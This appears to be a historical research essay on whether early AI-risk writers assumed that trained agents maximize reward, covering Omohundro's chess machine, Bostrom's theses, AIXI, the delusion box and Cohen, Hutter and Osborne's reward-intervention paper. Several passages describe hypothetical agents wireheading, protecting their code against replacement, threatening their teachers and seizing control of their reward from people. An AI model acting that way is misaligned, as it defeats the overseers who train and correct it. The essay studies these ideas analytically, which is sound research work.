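The same reasoning led Omohundro to predict that AIs "will work hard to avoid becoming wireheads", agents that get counterfeit utility by corrupting their own measure of success. The chess machine keeps a counter in memory of the games it has won, and it could increase the counter without playing. But like the planner that counted trash in the bin, it judges each option by its current utility function, and if that function counts games actually won, not the counter's value, tampering gains nothing. The machine can also predict that if it got into the habit of tampering, it would spend its time on the counter and win fewer games, so it has a reason to prevent the habit from forming.

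If the utility function refers to the counter instead, tampering scores best and the machine stops playing chess. Omohundro said the outcome depends "very critically" on how the builder formulates the function. He compared the machine that tampers to rats that, in a well-known experiment, gave up food and sex to press a lever that stimulated their pleasure centres.

One passage in the 2008 paper comes close to the reward-maximizer premise. Omohundro asked why people fall for counterfeit pleasures if rational agents would not. He wrote that if we had evolved a chess machine instead of designing it, and had kept it from reaching its own internals while it evolved, it might have acquired the goal of maximizing its win counter, because a higher counter would always have meant more wins. If we later gave it access to its internals, it would increase the counter directly. Selection would thus have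 produced an agent that pursues the signal instead of the task. But Omohundro said only that this might happen, and he gave a reason for it. He presented it as a danger that designers should avoid by giving the system a representation of its true goals. The passage is weak evidence for the predictive reading and no evidence for the definitional one.

Omohundro also described a real case of a corrupted measure. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the 1970s, rated its own rules by how often they contributed to good results. A rule arose that did nothing except find highly rated rules and list itself among their proposers, which earned it a very high rating. Nobody would suppose that the rule wanted a high rating, so the case shows that something selected by a score need not aim at that score, although Omohundro didn't draw that lesson.

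His conclusion caught on among the small group of people who wrote about the subject. In the 2014 paper *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reported a recent consensus that machines able to foresee the effects of modifying themselves would choose not to wirehead. He listed Omohundro and Yudkowsky among those who held this view.

Yampolskiy was not convinced. He argued that a machine that judges changes to its reward function correctly 99 percent of the time, but makes trillions of such decisions a second, will go astray as soon as someone turns it on. This assumes that the machine is constantly deciding whether to change its goals. A machine that rarely considers this, and checks carefully when it does, runs far less risk. Still, Yampolskiy had to argue that an advanced AI might wirehead, because the people he was answering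 thought it would not.

### The orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses

Most later writers know these ideas in the form Bostrom (2012) gave them in *The Superintelligent Will*, which defends two theses. One, the orthogonality thesis, holds that an agent's level of intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be.

By "intelligence" Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An agent can use that skill to pursue any goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach, so greater skill does not by itself bring a better goal. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths and be motivated by them. Bostrom noted that David Hume would have rejected this, since Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right, because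 a strong enough desire for something else could outweigh any beliefs that do motivate, or a mind could be extremely intelligent and never acquire those beliefs. Bostrom allowed some exceptions. For example, a very simple mind may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis concerns which minds are possible and has no bearing on which goals training would produce. Bostrom warned in a footnote that the thesis does not mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a goal of our choosing.

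The instrumental convergence thesis says that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means. Bostrom's argument for it has four premises:

1. An agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
2. Certain achievements would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations.
3. A sufficiently intelligent agent will recognize this.
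4. An agent that recognizes such a reason will tend to act on it, unless something else outweighs it.

So many intelligent agents will probably pursue those achievements, whatever they ultimately want. Bostrom discussed five of them: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even an agent with a modest goal may keep acquiring resources. One that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use them to check repeatedly that it has made 32, as long as it has no better use for them. An agent that cares only about calculating the digits of pi may cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yields more digits, but it will turn on us if it ever expects to get more digits by destroying humanity.

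Only the first premise concerns where an agent's goals come from, and Bostrom simply supposed it. He suggested three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. If its designers are competent, we can expect it to pursue "a particular goal set by the programmers". If they copied it from a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives. And if we know very little about its final goals, we can still predict some of its intermediate ones from the convergence thesis. He did not discuss an agent that gets its goals from being rewarded. The convergence thesis would apply to such an agent, and to one that wanted reward itself, just as it would to any other agent.

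### The paperclip maximizer reinterpreted

The paperclip example has acquired a second meaning since 2003. An older version of a wiki entry, *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), credits Bostrom with the first description and presents the example as showing that an AI with apparently harmless values could destroy humanity. Editors later changed both the credit and the lesson. A revision of LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer* traces the idea to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom around 2003. The Alignment Forum's *Paperclip Maximizer*, on a sister site for alignment researchers, credits Yudkowsky alone with the first mention, on the Extropians mailing list.

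According to the revised entries, the story's original lesson was about inner alignment. The designers gave the AI a goal other than making paperclips, but its "internal processes converged on a goal" that looks completely arbitrary to us. The Alignment Forum version cites a later statement by Yudkowsky for this. According to the entries, many people wrongly took the story to be about an AI that someone had told to make paperclips, which would be a failure of outer alignment, where people specify the wrong goal.

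Bostrom's paper supports only part of the correction. The popular picture of a factory owner who gives a careless instruction is indeed a misreading, because nobody in the paper asks for paperclips. But Bostrom blamed a mistake in designing the goal system, not an AI that received one goal and developed another. He also ended the discussion with a warning about outer alignment, saying that we should be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, "because we might get it".

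The correction fits Yudkowsky's own writing better, though the best evidence is a post from five years later. *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) describes what he expected to happen by default. Researchers with shallow insight build an AI, which improves itself haphazardly and may change its values in the process. Once it is intelligent enough to improve itself without such accidents, whatever values it then has are fixed forever. So by 2008 Yudkowsky thought that a powerful AI might end up with a goal no one had intended, and it is quite plausible that he had something similar in mind in 2003. The mechanism, though, is careless self-modification, not training, and the terms "inner" and "outer" alignment came into use only around 2019. The correction is believable as an account of what Yudkowsky meant, but mostly wrong as an account of the version Bostrom published.

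In both versions the AI wants paperclips and would not accept reward as a substitute. The revised version fits even less well with the premise that trained agents maximize reward, because the AI doesn't adopt the goal its designers tried to give it.

### From utility to reward

These writers did not assume that trained agents would maximize reward, but that is only a limited defence of them. A utility function that programmers write by hand is also an idealization. Omohundro's chess machine resists tampering only if its internal model correctly represents "games of chess" and "winning", and nobody knew how to guarantee that. A machine learns about the world through its sensors, so a goal about real games has to keep referring to those games even when something fools the sensors. Moreover, nobody types the goal into the code of a modern neural network. The early arguments avoid a mistake about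 what training does largely because they start after training is over, so they don't show that these writers understood training.

A reader could easily get from these arguments to the premise that trained agents maximize reward. Someone who wants to apply the arguments to a system in a laboratory will look for its utility function, and the closest thing to it is the reward function, which a designer also writes. If the reader treats the two as the same, an argument about what utility maximizers do becomes a prediction about every system trained with rewards.

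Yampolskiy equated the two terms when he wrote about preserving machines' "reward functions (aka utility functions)". He also wrote that simple AIs, such as the reinforcement learning agents of the time, do wirehead, because they "only care about the reward signal".

Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, who worked at the organization that became MIRI, explained in a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) that by an advanced AI's goal system they meant that of a future AI with a utility function that values states of the world. They did not mean the reinforcement learning agents of the day, "whose only goal is to maximize expected reward". They wrote that such a reinforcement learning agent might hijack its own reward function, and might never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware.

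This footnote helps both sides. Muehlhauser and Helm explicitly set reward maximizers aside, so their case did not rest on them. But they also stated as fact that existing reinforcement learning agents want only reward. On the wireheading point they cited theoretical work about idealized agents, for which the claim may well be true, but they gave no reason to think that it carries over to trained ones. It is hard to read "agents" charitably as learning algorithms, whose target really is expected reward, because hijacking a reward function is something a policy would have to do. The footnote is better evidence for the definitional reading than anything Turner quoted, although the paper's argument doesn't need the claim.

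Two researchers later described how they had thought about the problem in those years, in the 2023 discussion of what the field had believed before 2020. Paul Christiano, who went on to work on learning from human feedback at OpenAI, said that his opinions about alignment had been much worse between 2012 and 2014. He still thought it had been a useful exercise to look for a utility function that would be safe to optimize, but by 2015 he no longer believed it had much direct relevance.

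Shah had read almost nothing in the field when he joined it in late 2017. He recalled thinking that the task was to "construct a utility function for an AI system to optimize" and that the fragility of value was a key difficulty. In hindsight, he called this view clearly wrong. He wrote a series of posts on value learning in late 2018, mainly because he thought people on LessWrong were "way too anchored" on the same framing. He himself worried about fragile values until about mid-2019.

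Christiano and Shah were recalling this years later, but both were admitting to mistakes, which makes their accounts easier to believe. They admitted that they had asked which goal would be safe for a powerful machine to pursue when nobody knew how to make a machine pursue any particular goal. Turner criticized that habit too. But neither Christiano nor Shah said that he had expected a trained agent to want its reward signal. At most they assumed that a machine will pursue whatever its designer writes down, as in the 2019 sentence that Turner criticized. To expect a trash robot to go for the button, they would also have had to assume that it would pursue the number the function returns instead of what the function describes. Omohundro had already explained why an agent that cares about the world would not do that.

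## Where reward maximizers do appear: AIXI, wireheading and Bostrom

While Omohundro and Yudkowsky were writing about machines with goals in the outside world, other theorists started from reinforcement learning. They studied an agent defined to maximize only reward, and several argued that it would take over the source of its reward. The argument is sound for that agent. In 2014 Bostrom extended it to reinforcement learning in general, and his version is the best evidence for Turner's charge.

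### Hutter's equation

Marcus Hutter devised AIXI in the early 2000s as a mathematical definition of the best possible agent for an environment it knows nothing about in advance. The whole model fits on one line, as Hutter's survey *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) points out. At step k, AIXI takes the action

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

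The symbols in round brackets show what each maximum or sum ranges over. The line is easiest to read from the right. The letter q stands for a program that might be generating everything the agent perceives, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. The last sum includes only programs that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, output exactly the observations o₁ to oₘ and the rewards r₁ to rₘ. This excludes any program that contradicts the agent's past experience. Each remaining program has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), which is about one in a thousand for a 10-bit program and one in a million for a 20-bit program. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces this weighting to Epicurus, who advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and to Ockham, who preferred the simplest.

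The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until step m, the last step the agent plans for. Each Σ to the left of the bracket averages over what the environment might send back, and each max represents the agent then choosing its best action. The "arg max" at the front returns the first action of the best plan.

The agent in the equation values only reward and uses observations as evidence about which rewards will follow. AIXI maximizes reward because Hutter wrote reward into the rule by which it chooses, not because of any training. It is impossible to build because no computer could calculate what it would do. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) identifies this as the main difficulty with the theory.

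Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, worked with Hutter to turn the theory into a measure of intelligence. They scored a policy π by

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where μ is an environment, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the policy can expect there. AIXI has the highest possible score. But a high score, like being optimal for reward, depends on what a policy earns and not on its motive. Legg and Hutter could therefore equate intelligence with earning reward in many environments without assuming that intelligent agents want reward.

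### Would AIXI take the button?

LessWrong's wiki credits Yudkowsky with an early argument, on the SL4 mailing list, that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

Hutter was less sure. In his 2005 book on the theory, he wrote that very intelligent agents might raise their rewards by manipulating or threatening their human teachers, and that AIXI might hack into its reward feedback directly. But he expected AIXI not to hack its feedback where reward served survival, since hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long run. He compared this to the way most people avoid hard drugs. In 2012 Yudkowsky wrote that Hutter had come to realize, after talking to staff of the institute that became MIRI, that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button. Hutter denied ever saying this and called the matter "mainly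 open questions". Yudkowsky conceded that he might have misremembered.

Yudkowsky had the better argument on the substance. Survival matters to AIXI only as a way to collect more reward. If hacking its reward channel would shorten its life, the equation may favour not hacking, as Hutter said. If AIXI can hack the channel and stay safe, the equation favours doing both.

Daniel Dewey reached a similar conclusion in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He argued that agents like AIXI will find and alter whatever part of their environment generates their rewards. In his view, an agent that depends on people for its rewards will try to replace those people with a more reliable mechanism. As a remedy, he proposed an agent that doesn't know its own utility function and treats its experience as evidence about it.

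None of these writers was making a mistake about training, because they were all discussing agents that maximize reward by definition.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau studied the problem more formally in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the world and an agent's senses and runs any program the agent gives it. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. They asked which of four agents, all modelled on AIXI, would reprogram it. The agents differ only in what they value and how they weigh the future.

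The reinforcement learning agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of what it observes. It can therefore program the box to report a reward of 1 forever. Let P be the probability it assigns to the existence of the box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than P. Leaving it alone is worth less than P × r̄ + (1 − P). The first exceeds the second once

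P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

So an agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. It may well do so sooner, because the calculation generously assumes that honest work would earn a perfect reward if there were no box.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, and less the longer it takes. It judges success only by what it observes, so it will use the box if faking the right observations is quicker than actually reaching the goal. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each correct forecast of its next observation, so it programs the box to produce a sequence it can always predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which values ruling out hypotheses about its environment, has a reason to leave the box alone, because it learns very little from a signal it wrote itself.

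So an agent can delude itself even if it never receives a reward. Reward is only the most familiar example of an input that an agent's utility can depend on. The goal-seeking agent deludes itself because its utility also depends on its own inputs, like that of the version of Omohundro's chess machine that valued the counter in its memory.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. They considered a simple case in which the only possible replacement for the reinforcement learning agent is a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and sets the box to report zero. The original agent can get perfect reward for as long as its code survives, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. It can also fake the reward while letting other information through, which allows it to keep watching for threats.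 This undercuts Hutter's hope that AIXI's interest in survival would stop it from hacking, because such an agent would hack its reward and then put all its effort into staying alive.

Ring and Orseau presented these results as "statements" with supporting "arguments", which Bill Hibbard noted in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) were not complete proofs. Hibbard still accepted the problem, and proposed defining an agent's utility in terms of its internal model of the environment, so that faking its inputs would not increase its utility.

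By this time it was common to distinguish reinforcement learning agents from agents with utility functions over states of the world. The post *Superintelligence and wireheading* begins with its writer's "vague impression" that wireheading was a risk for the first kind, which would be keen to control their reward channel, but not for the second. It goes on to argue that the second kind may wirehead too, if parts of the algorithm become much more capable than the rest. "Reinforcement learning" is a family of training methods, but here the term also implied a motive, which makes it easy to confuse how an agent was trained with what it wants.

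### Page 253 of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much larger audience. Its twelfth chapter surveys ways to give a machine good values, including reinforcement learning. The sentence Turner quotes is from the chapter's closing synopsis, where Bostrom writes that methods for solving reinforcement learning problems typically involve "creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". He adds that this tends to produce wireheading as the system becomes more intelligent, and concludes that the approach looks unpromising.

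Bostrom's fuller discussion comes some twenty pages earlier and takes up about a page. He explains that the learning algorithm often builds an evaluation function, which estimates the value of situations or actions. For example, a program can learn backgammon by gradually improving its evaluations of board positions. Bostrom argues that such a program is learning what is useful for a fixed goal, "to maximize future reward", rather than learning values. He therefore expects any reinforcement learner to wirehead if its model of the world is good enough for it to recognize wireheading as a way to maximize reward.

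His inference runs as follows:

1. A reinforcement learning problem is the problem of getting as much reward as possible.
2. A system that someone creates to solve such problems seeks to maximize its reward.
3. If a system seeks to maximize its reward and understands the world well enough, it will see that it can get more by seizing the signal.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent reinforcement learner will probably wirehead.

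Step 1 describes the task that designers set, and step 2 describes what the resulting system pursues, so the move from 1 to 2 needs support. Step 2 is true by construction for AIXI, or for any planner that searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward. For a policy trained with REINFORCE, it is a prediction about the outcome of training, and Bostrom gives no reason to believe it.

Systems with evaluation functions, the kind Bostrom describes, fall in between. Suppose the trash robot keeps a table with an estimate Q of the reward for each action, and always takes the action with the highest estimate. All the estimates start at 0, and after each action the robot moves that action's estimate halfway towards the reward it received. (A real method would also include later rewards.) If the robot happens to try binning first and gets a reward of 1 each time, Q for binning rises to 0.5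 and then to 0.75. Q for pressing the button stays at 0, because the robot has never pressed it. The robot does choose actions by their estimated reward, as Bostrom says, but the estimates reflect only what it has tried, so it could keep ignoring the button even if nothing stopped it from pressing it. To choose the button for its reward, the robot would need either to have pressed it by chance or to have a model of the world that predicts what pressing would do.

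Bostrom included the second condition by requiring a sophisticated world model. He also limited his claim about goals to apply only "insofar as" a reinforcement learning agent can be described as having a final goal. His conclusion is correct for a machine that plans with a detailed world model and judges its plans by predicted reward. But the synopsis omits the qualification about final goals and makes a claim about what reinforcement learning methods typically produce, which treats the goal of the problem as the goal of the system.

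This comes closer to the definitional reading than anything in Omohundro or Yudkowsky. Everitt and Hutter (2016) used similar language, citing Bostrom on the need for robust goals and writing that the goal of a reinforcement learning agent "is to optimise a reward signal". But they drew the opposite practical conclusion from Bostrom, calling reinforcement learning the most promising framework for controlling generally intelligent agents. One contemporary critic of the book complained that both Bostrom and Yudkowsky saw intelligent systems as "reward-maximizers". That is unfair to Yudkowsky, whose early agents had goals about the world, but it shows that Turner was not the first to read Bostrom this way.

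### Turner's attack and the replies

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner called the passage "nonsense". He repeated that reward serves to update the network, and claimed that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally seeks to maximize reward. He guessed that the error came from inherited wording. In his account, control theorists in the 1950s reasonably spoke of minimizing cost, reinforcement learning researchers had picked up the habit by the 1990s and spoke of maximizing reward, and Bostrom repeated the phrase in 2014.

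Turner said this mistaken idea had led him to misdirect thousands of hours of his work into theorems about power-seeking. He also thought later developments were embarrassing for Bostrom, because reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a language model according to people's ratings of its answers, had become the best available tool for aligning AI systems.

Some of these claims go too far. Hutter reports that by 2011 an approximation of AIXI had learned to play Pac-Man and Kuhn poker without knowing the rules. That program planned with a model it had learned from experience, so it was a small reward maximizer. Turner accepted in the comments that AIXI maximizes reward in theory, but he thought it used computing power poorly and pointed out that this kind of direct search had not worked at scale. The success of training with human feedback doesn't refute Bostrom either, since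 he predicted wireheading for systems that had become much more intelligent.

Several commenters defended Bostrom on historical grounds. One objected that proximal policy optimization, Turner's main example, dates from 2017, so *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, could hardly have been about it. Others answered that the algorithm is a refinement of REINFORCE, which had used reward in the same way since 1992. The first commenter conceded the point about dates but replied that Bostrom had specified that he meant algorithms with evaluation functions. These functions estimate how an action will affect the sum of future rewards, and methods that use them are meant to maximize that sum more consistently than REINFORCE does.

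Bostrom's mistake was to generalize from the systems he described, even though a well-known method of a different kind had existed for two decades. The rejoinder about 1992 doesn't show that he was wrong about those systems.

Another commenter argued that researchers in the 1990s had a richer picture of reinforcement learning than Turner allowed. They expected simple trial-and-error methods to eventually produce systems that model the world and plan, and hardly anyone thought the simple methods would be enough for general intelligence. The commenter also argued that, with enough search, errors in AlphaZero's network evaluations stop mattering and the program converges on the true reward. Earlier Go programs gave up territory when they were ahead because their reward depended on winning, not the margin. Turner replied that AlphaZero plays extremely well even without search, so most of its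 skill lies in the learned evaluations, which need not track reward exactly.

Both were right about AlphaZero, but AlphaZero is a poor test of Bostrom's claim. In a simulated board game, the rules that define a win also produce the reward, and AlphaZero has no model of the computer that records it. It can't choose to get reward without winning, because its search doesn't represent that option. A planner in the physical world could represent that option, which is why Bostrom's condition about the world model matters so much.

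Defenders of the passage also pointed out that Bostrom's agent learns while it acts in the world, whereas developers typically train a chatbot on people's ratings and then release it with its weights fixed. An agent that keeps learning is more likely to wirehead, because it has more chances to fall into the habit of pressing its reward button, as the REINFORCE robot did. But it can form that habit without wanting reward beforehand, so learning during deployment doesn't supply the step missing from Bostrom's argument.

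One participant in the discussion did offer an argument for the predictive reading. If the training algorithm optimizes for reward and can produce agents that themselves learn and adapt, the strongest agents will have learned a general procedure for increasing reward in new circumstances. On this view, an agent optimized for reward differs from one motivated by it only in capability. Bostrom's passage would have been much stronger with this argument. It isn't conclusive, though, because an agent could adapt just as well by pursuing whatever task it faces, as long as success at the task brings reward.

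### From "optimized for" to "optimal for"

A commenter who sided with Turner wrote with dismay that the LessWrong community had completely missed the idea of reward as a multiplier on updates. A researcher who had been at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI from 2017 to 2021 disputed this. People there had described policy-gradient methods as giving more weight to rewarded sequences of actions since at least 2016, and most of the doctoral students had programmed such methods themselves. The researcher agreed that there had been a good deal of confusion, but thought it came from people moving from "this policy is optimized for X" to "this policy is optimal for X" without noticing. The researcher saw Bostrom's passage as an example, since the optimal policy does wirehead wherever that yields the most reward.

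The researcher remembered several reasons for the move. People at MIRI studied idealized agents because they thought we would be badly confused if we couldn't reason about even those, and because a global optimum is often easier to analyse than the point where training actually stops. Others thought the AI systems of the time were so weak that an optimal agent seemed a better guide to powerful future systems. The most celebrated systems of the mid-2010s, DeepMind's Atari-playing program DQN and its Go program AlphaGo, both had a component that looked for the actions with the highest learned value, and many people expected general AI to work in a similar way. The pioneers of reinforcement learning also talked like this. It is also hard to keep "optimized for", "optimizing for" and "optimal for" distinct in ordinary conversation.

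Turner found the list reasonable but doubted that these people had fully absorbed the idea. He wrote that if alignment researchers had felt the point "deep within their bones", they would have felt little temptation to make this kind of mistake.

This exchange is good evidence for the working-assumption reading, at least for the years around 2017. An insider who rejected Turner's diagnosis still reported that many people reasoned as if trained agents would be optimal for reward, although they could have explained the update rule correctly. But these are recollections from years later, and they don't identify whose published arguments depended on this mistake. The assumption was also partly reasonable, because in 2016 it was a sensible bet that advanced AI would plan with an explicit model of reward, even though developers of language models later took a different approach.

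### Six assumptions

In 2022 Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne published *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, the paper that Bengio cited on a slide in the talk Turner attended. It states the kind of premises that Bostrom left unstated. In its main example, a box displays a number showing how good the state of the world is, and a camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent can explain its rewards in two ways. The distant hypothesis is that reward depends on the number on the box, and the near hypothesis is that it depends on the number the camera sees. Both fit everything that has happened so far, but the agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

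Cohen, Hutter and Osborne make six assumptions. They assume that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about how its unknown environment works at least as well as a human would, and that it understands what it stands to gain and lose by learning and acts rationally on that understanding. They also assume that it has no strong built-in bias against the near hypothesis, and that it would lose little by running an experiment to test that hypothesis against its rival. From these four assumptions they conclude that the agent would take control of its reward. To get from there to catastrophe, they add that an agent with enough options can probably achieve whatever no theoretical argument rules out, and that it can probably beat less capable opponents, including us, if winning is possible.

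The trash robot shows that a planner that maximizes expected reward will test the button even if it considers the near hypothesis unlikely. Suppose the robot has 100 steps and each piece of trash takes five. Cleaning earns a reward of 20 whether the reward comes from the trash or from the button. If the robot instead walks two steps to the button and presses it, it will either find that the button works and earn 98, or go back to cleaning with time for 19 pieces. If p is the probability that the button is the source, the expected reward from the detour is 98p + 19(1 − p), which exceeds 20 when p is above 1 in 79.

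As Cohen interprets it, the first assumption contains the premise. Critics had objected that an advanced agent may well work out where its reward comes from without caring about reward. For example, a monk can realize that narcotics would feel more intensely rewarding than meditation, and refuse them because they would change what the monk pursues. Cohen replied that the environment in the first assumption includes how it produces rewards, so the assumption does entail that the agent deliberately models the origin of its reward. He regretted that the paper hadn't made this clearer. He also argued that if an agent refines its idea of success according to observed reward, and then pursues success, it is deliberately optimizing reward, whatever its deeper motives.

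That conditional is true, but a trained policy doesn't have to meet its condition. The monk understands accurately where pleasure comes from but doesn't make it the goal. Forming good hypotheses about reward gives an agent a reason to seize it only if the agent already treats reward as the measure of success. AIXI does, because the bracketed term in Hutter's equation is the sum of rewards that AIXI maximizes. For a trained policy, the first assumption is a prediction about what the policy will come to care about, and it needs evidence from training.

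## Early warnings that a learner may not acquire the goal it was trained on

The best-known evidence about what a learner comes to value is from biology. Natural selection has shaped animals by a single standard, reproductive fitness, for hundreds of millions of years, yet no animal seems to pursue fitness itself. Yudkowsky wrote two essays about this in November 2007, almost fifteen years before Turner's essay. One reply to Turner is that nobody who had understood those two essays could have expected reward to produce reward maximizers.

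### Taste buds and contraception

The standard is inclusive genetic fitness. An animal adds to it by having offspring or by helping its relatives have more. This help is weighted by how closely they are related, which is a half for a full sibling and an eighth for a cousin. A gene that makes an animal give up one offspring so that its full sister can raise three more will tend to spread, because three offspring weighted at a half each count for more than the one given up.

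People who deliberately pursued this standard would behave very differently from real people, who use contraception and eat candy that is bad for them. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined such people having sex only to reproduce, and eating only because they had worked out that reproduction requires food. Grandmothers would babysit until they became a net drain on the family, and would then kill themselves.

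Yudkowsky attributed the difference to the limits of early brains. Eating sugary food in autumn helps an animal store fat, which helps it survive the winter, mate in spring and have offspring in summer. Early brains could not follow that chain to its end, so genes could not make animals aim at having offspring. Instead, genes built brains that find something near the start of the chain rewarding, such as the taste of an apple, and each animal learned where to find apples. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get calories and sex, because they already wanted those. In the past, getting them usually led to more children. We still want them, though with cheap chocolate and reliable contraception they often don't lead to more children.

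Yudkowsky (2007), in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, explained that something can be optimized by a standard without optimizing for it. A screwdriver's purpose is in its designer's mind, and a Phillips screwdriver won't reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw. Similarly, our taste buds exist because ancestors who liked sugar had more children, but nothing in a taste bud refers to children. He wrote that anyone who had the goal of spreading their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. Mikulik illustrated the same distinction with a bottle cap twelve years later.

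*Thou Art Godshatter* is more cautious about minds in general. Yudkowsky thought that a creature whose only aim is to reproduce was possible in principle. It wouldn't need hunger, because it would know that starving would end its chances of reproducing. He argued that evolution hadn't produced one mainly because "evolution is stupid" and can't redesign a whole brain at once, and also because the first brains could use only short-term desires. He thought another billion years of selection might produce one.

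Neither essay makes a claim about AI, and a reader who applied the second to AI could easily be reassured. Yudkowsky contrasted evolution with a human engineer, who would simply have written the goal of reproduction into a creature that could plan. This contrast fits his other writing from those years, in which programmers supply the goal, and is not a warning that training will fail to instil one.

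Yudkowsky (2006) did connect evolution with AI in a book chapter he was drafting at the time, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which came out in 2008. He noted that natural selection produced humans by retaining chance mutations that worked, and that AI researchers might likewise accumulate algorithms that work without deeply understanding the combined system, and believe without good reason that it will be friendly. His worry there was that researchers wouldn't understand how the system works. Item 16 of *AGI Ruin* explicitly argues that an AI, like a human, won't internalize the standard that shaped it, but these early texts leave readers to draw that conclusion.

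### Tiny smiling faces

The same chapter discusses a training signal much more directly. Bill Hibbard, who later responded to the delusion box, proposed in 2001 that machines should learn to love us. Researchers would first build simple machines that learned to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, so that our happiness reinforced those machines positively and our unhappiness negatively. These machines would also learn to predict human happiness and "use those predictions as emotional values".

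Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the recognizer responded to a tiny picture of a smiley face as it did to a smiling human. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work perfectly. Once it was superintelligent and could build things out of molecules, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Nobody would have taught the recognizer to exclude these faces, because they didn't exist during its training. In an email to Hibbard, *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) added that by then it would be too late to correct the machine, because "your frantic frowns are outweighed" by the vast number of little faces.

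Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) explains why the recognizer might go wrong. Training examples never determine how to classify everything else. If an image has three pixels, each black or white, there are 8 possible images and 2⁸, or 256, ways to sort them into smiles and other things. If a trainer labels five of the images, there are still 2³, or 8, ways to sort the other three. Yudkowsky's example was a black-and-white image 256 pixels square. The number of such images has almost twenty thousand digits, and the number of ways to sort them is 2 raised to the number of images. The machine learns one of the sortings that fit its labels, depending on how it generalizes, and it may not generalize as its trainer would.

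This prediction is about a wrongly generalized concept and does not assume that the machine wants reward. Suppose we give the trash robot a recognizer for full bins that also responds to drawings of them. If the robot's goal is to have as many full bins as possible, as the recognizer counts them, it might cover the walls with drawings. A reward maximizer would instead hold one drawing in front of its camera or, better still, tamper with the recognizer so that it always gave the highest score. Yudkowsky's machine converts a galaxy into faces, which makes sense only if it cares how many faces there are.

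He then supposed that the recognizer had learned exactly what people mean by a smile, and argued that a superintelligence would still wire your face into a permanent smile and start making copies. The concept of a smile is right, but smiling is a poor substitute for happiness. Again the machine's goal is a state of the world, which a false signal would not achieve.

Yudkowsky did assume that the machine would maximize something, but he got this from Hibbard's design, in which a planner predicts happiness and values what it predicts. He described the general scheme as a classifier hooked up to "an expected utility maximizer". Like AIXI, such a planner is a maximizer by construction.

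Yudkowsky had less reason to assume that the machine would adopt the recognizer's verdicts as its goal. Hibbard wrote of both hard-wiring values and reinforcing behaviour, which could have very different results. If smiles only reinforced the machine's behaviour, then by the reasoning of *Thou Art Godshatter* it would end up wanting to do various things that used to bring smiles, such as telling jokes or running errands. Yudkowsky had published that essay nine months before *Magical Categories* but did not apply its reasoning there. He assumed, as Shah and Krasheninnikov did in their 2019 sentence, that a machine will pursue the goal its designers specify. That is a mistake about training if Hibbard's machine learns its values by reinforcement, but not if engineers build them in.

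In the emails, Yudkowsky wrote that he would have liked to use AIXI as a mathematically clear example of "a similar FAI [Friendly AI] problem", but that introducing it would have taken too much space. AIXI's problem is that it maximizes reward itself, not that it generalizes a concept wrongly. Yudkowsky seems to have seen little need to separate the two problems. He also told Hibbard that what he would call reinforcement learning was not adequate for intelligence. He therefore had little reason to predict what goals an advanced agent trained that way would have, which counts against the predictive reading.

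### Hibbard's answer

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason. He argued that Yudkowsky's story required a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. He also said Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework, with one primitive type of neural network.

Yudkowsky replied that any computer can tell the two apart, because the images consist of different pixels, and that the question is whether it will put them in the same class. Hibbard accepted this wording as better but still thought the argument failed. In a later email, Hibbard (2006) pointed out that people broadly agree about what is human, and argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as we do if its classifications were reinforced for agreeing with ours.

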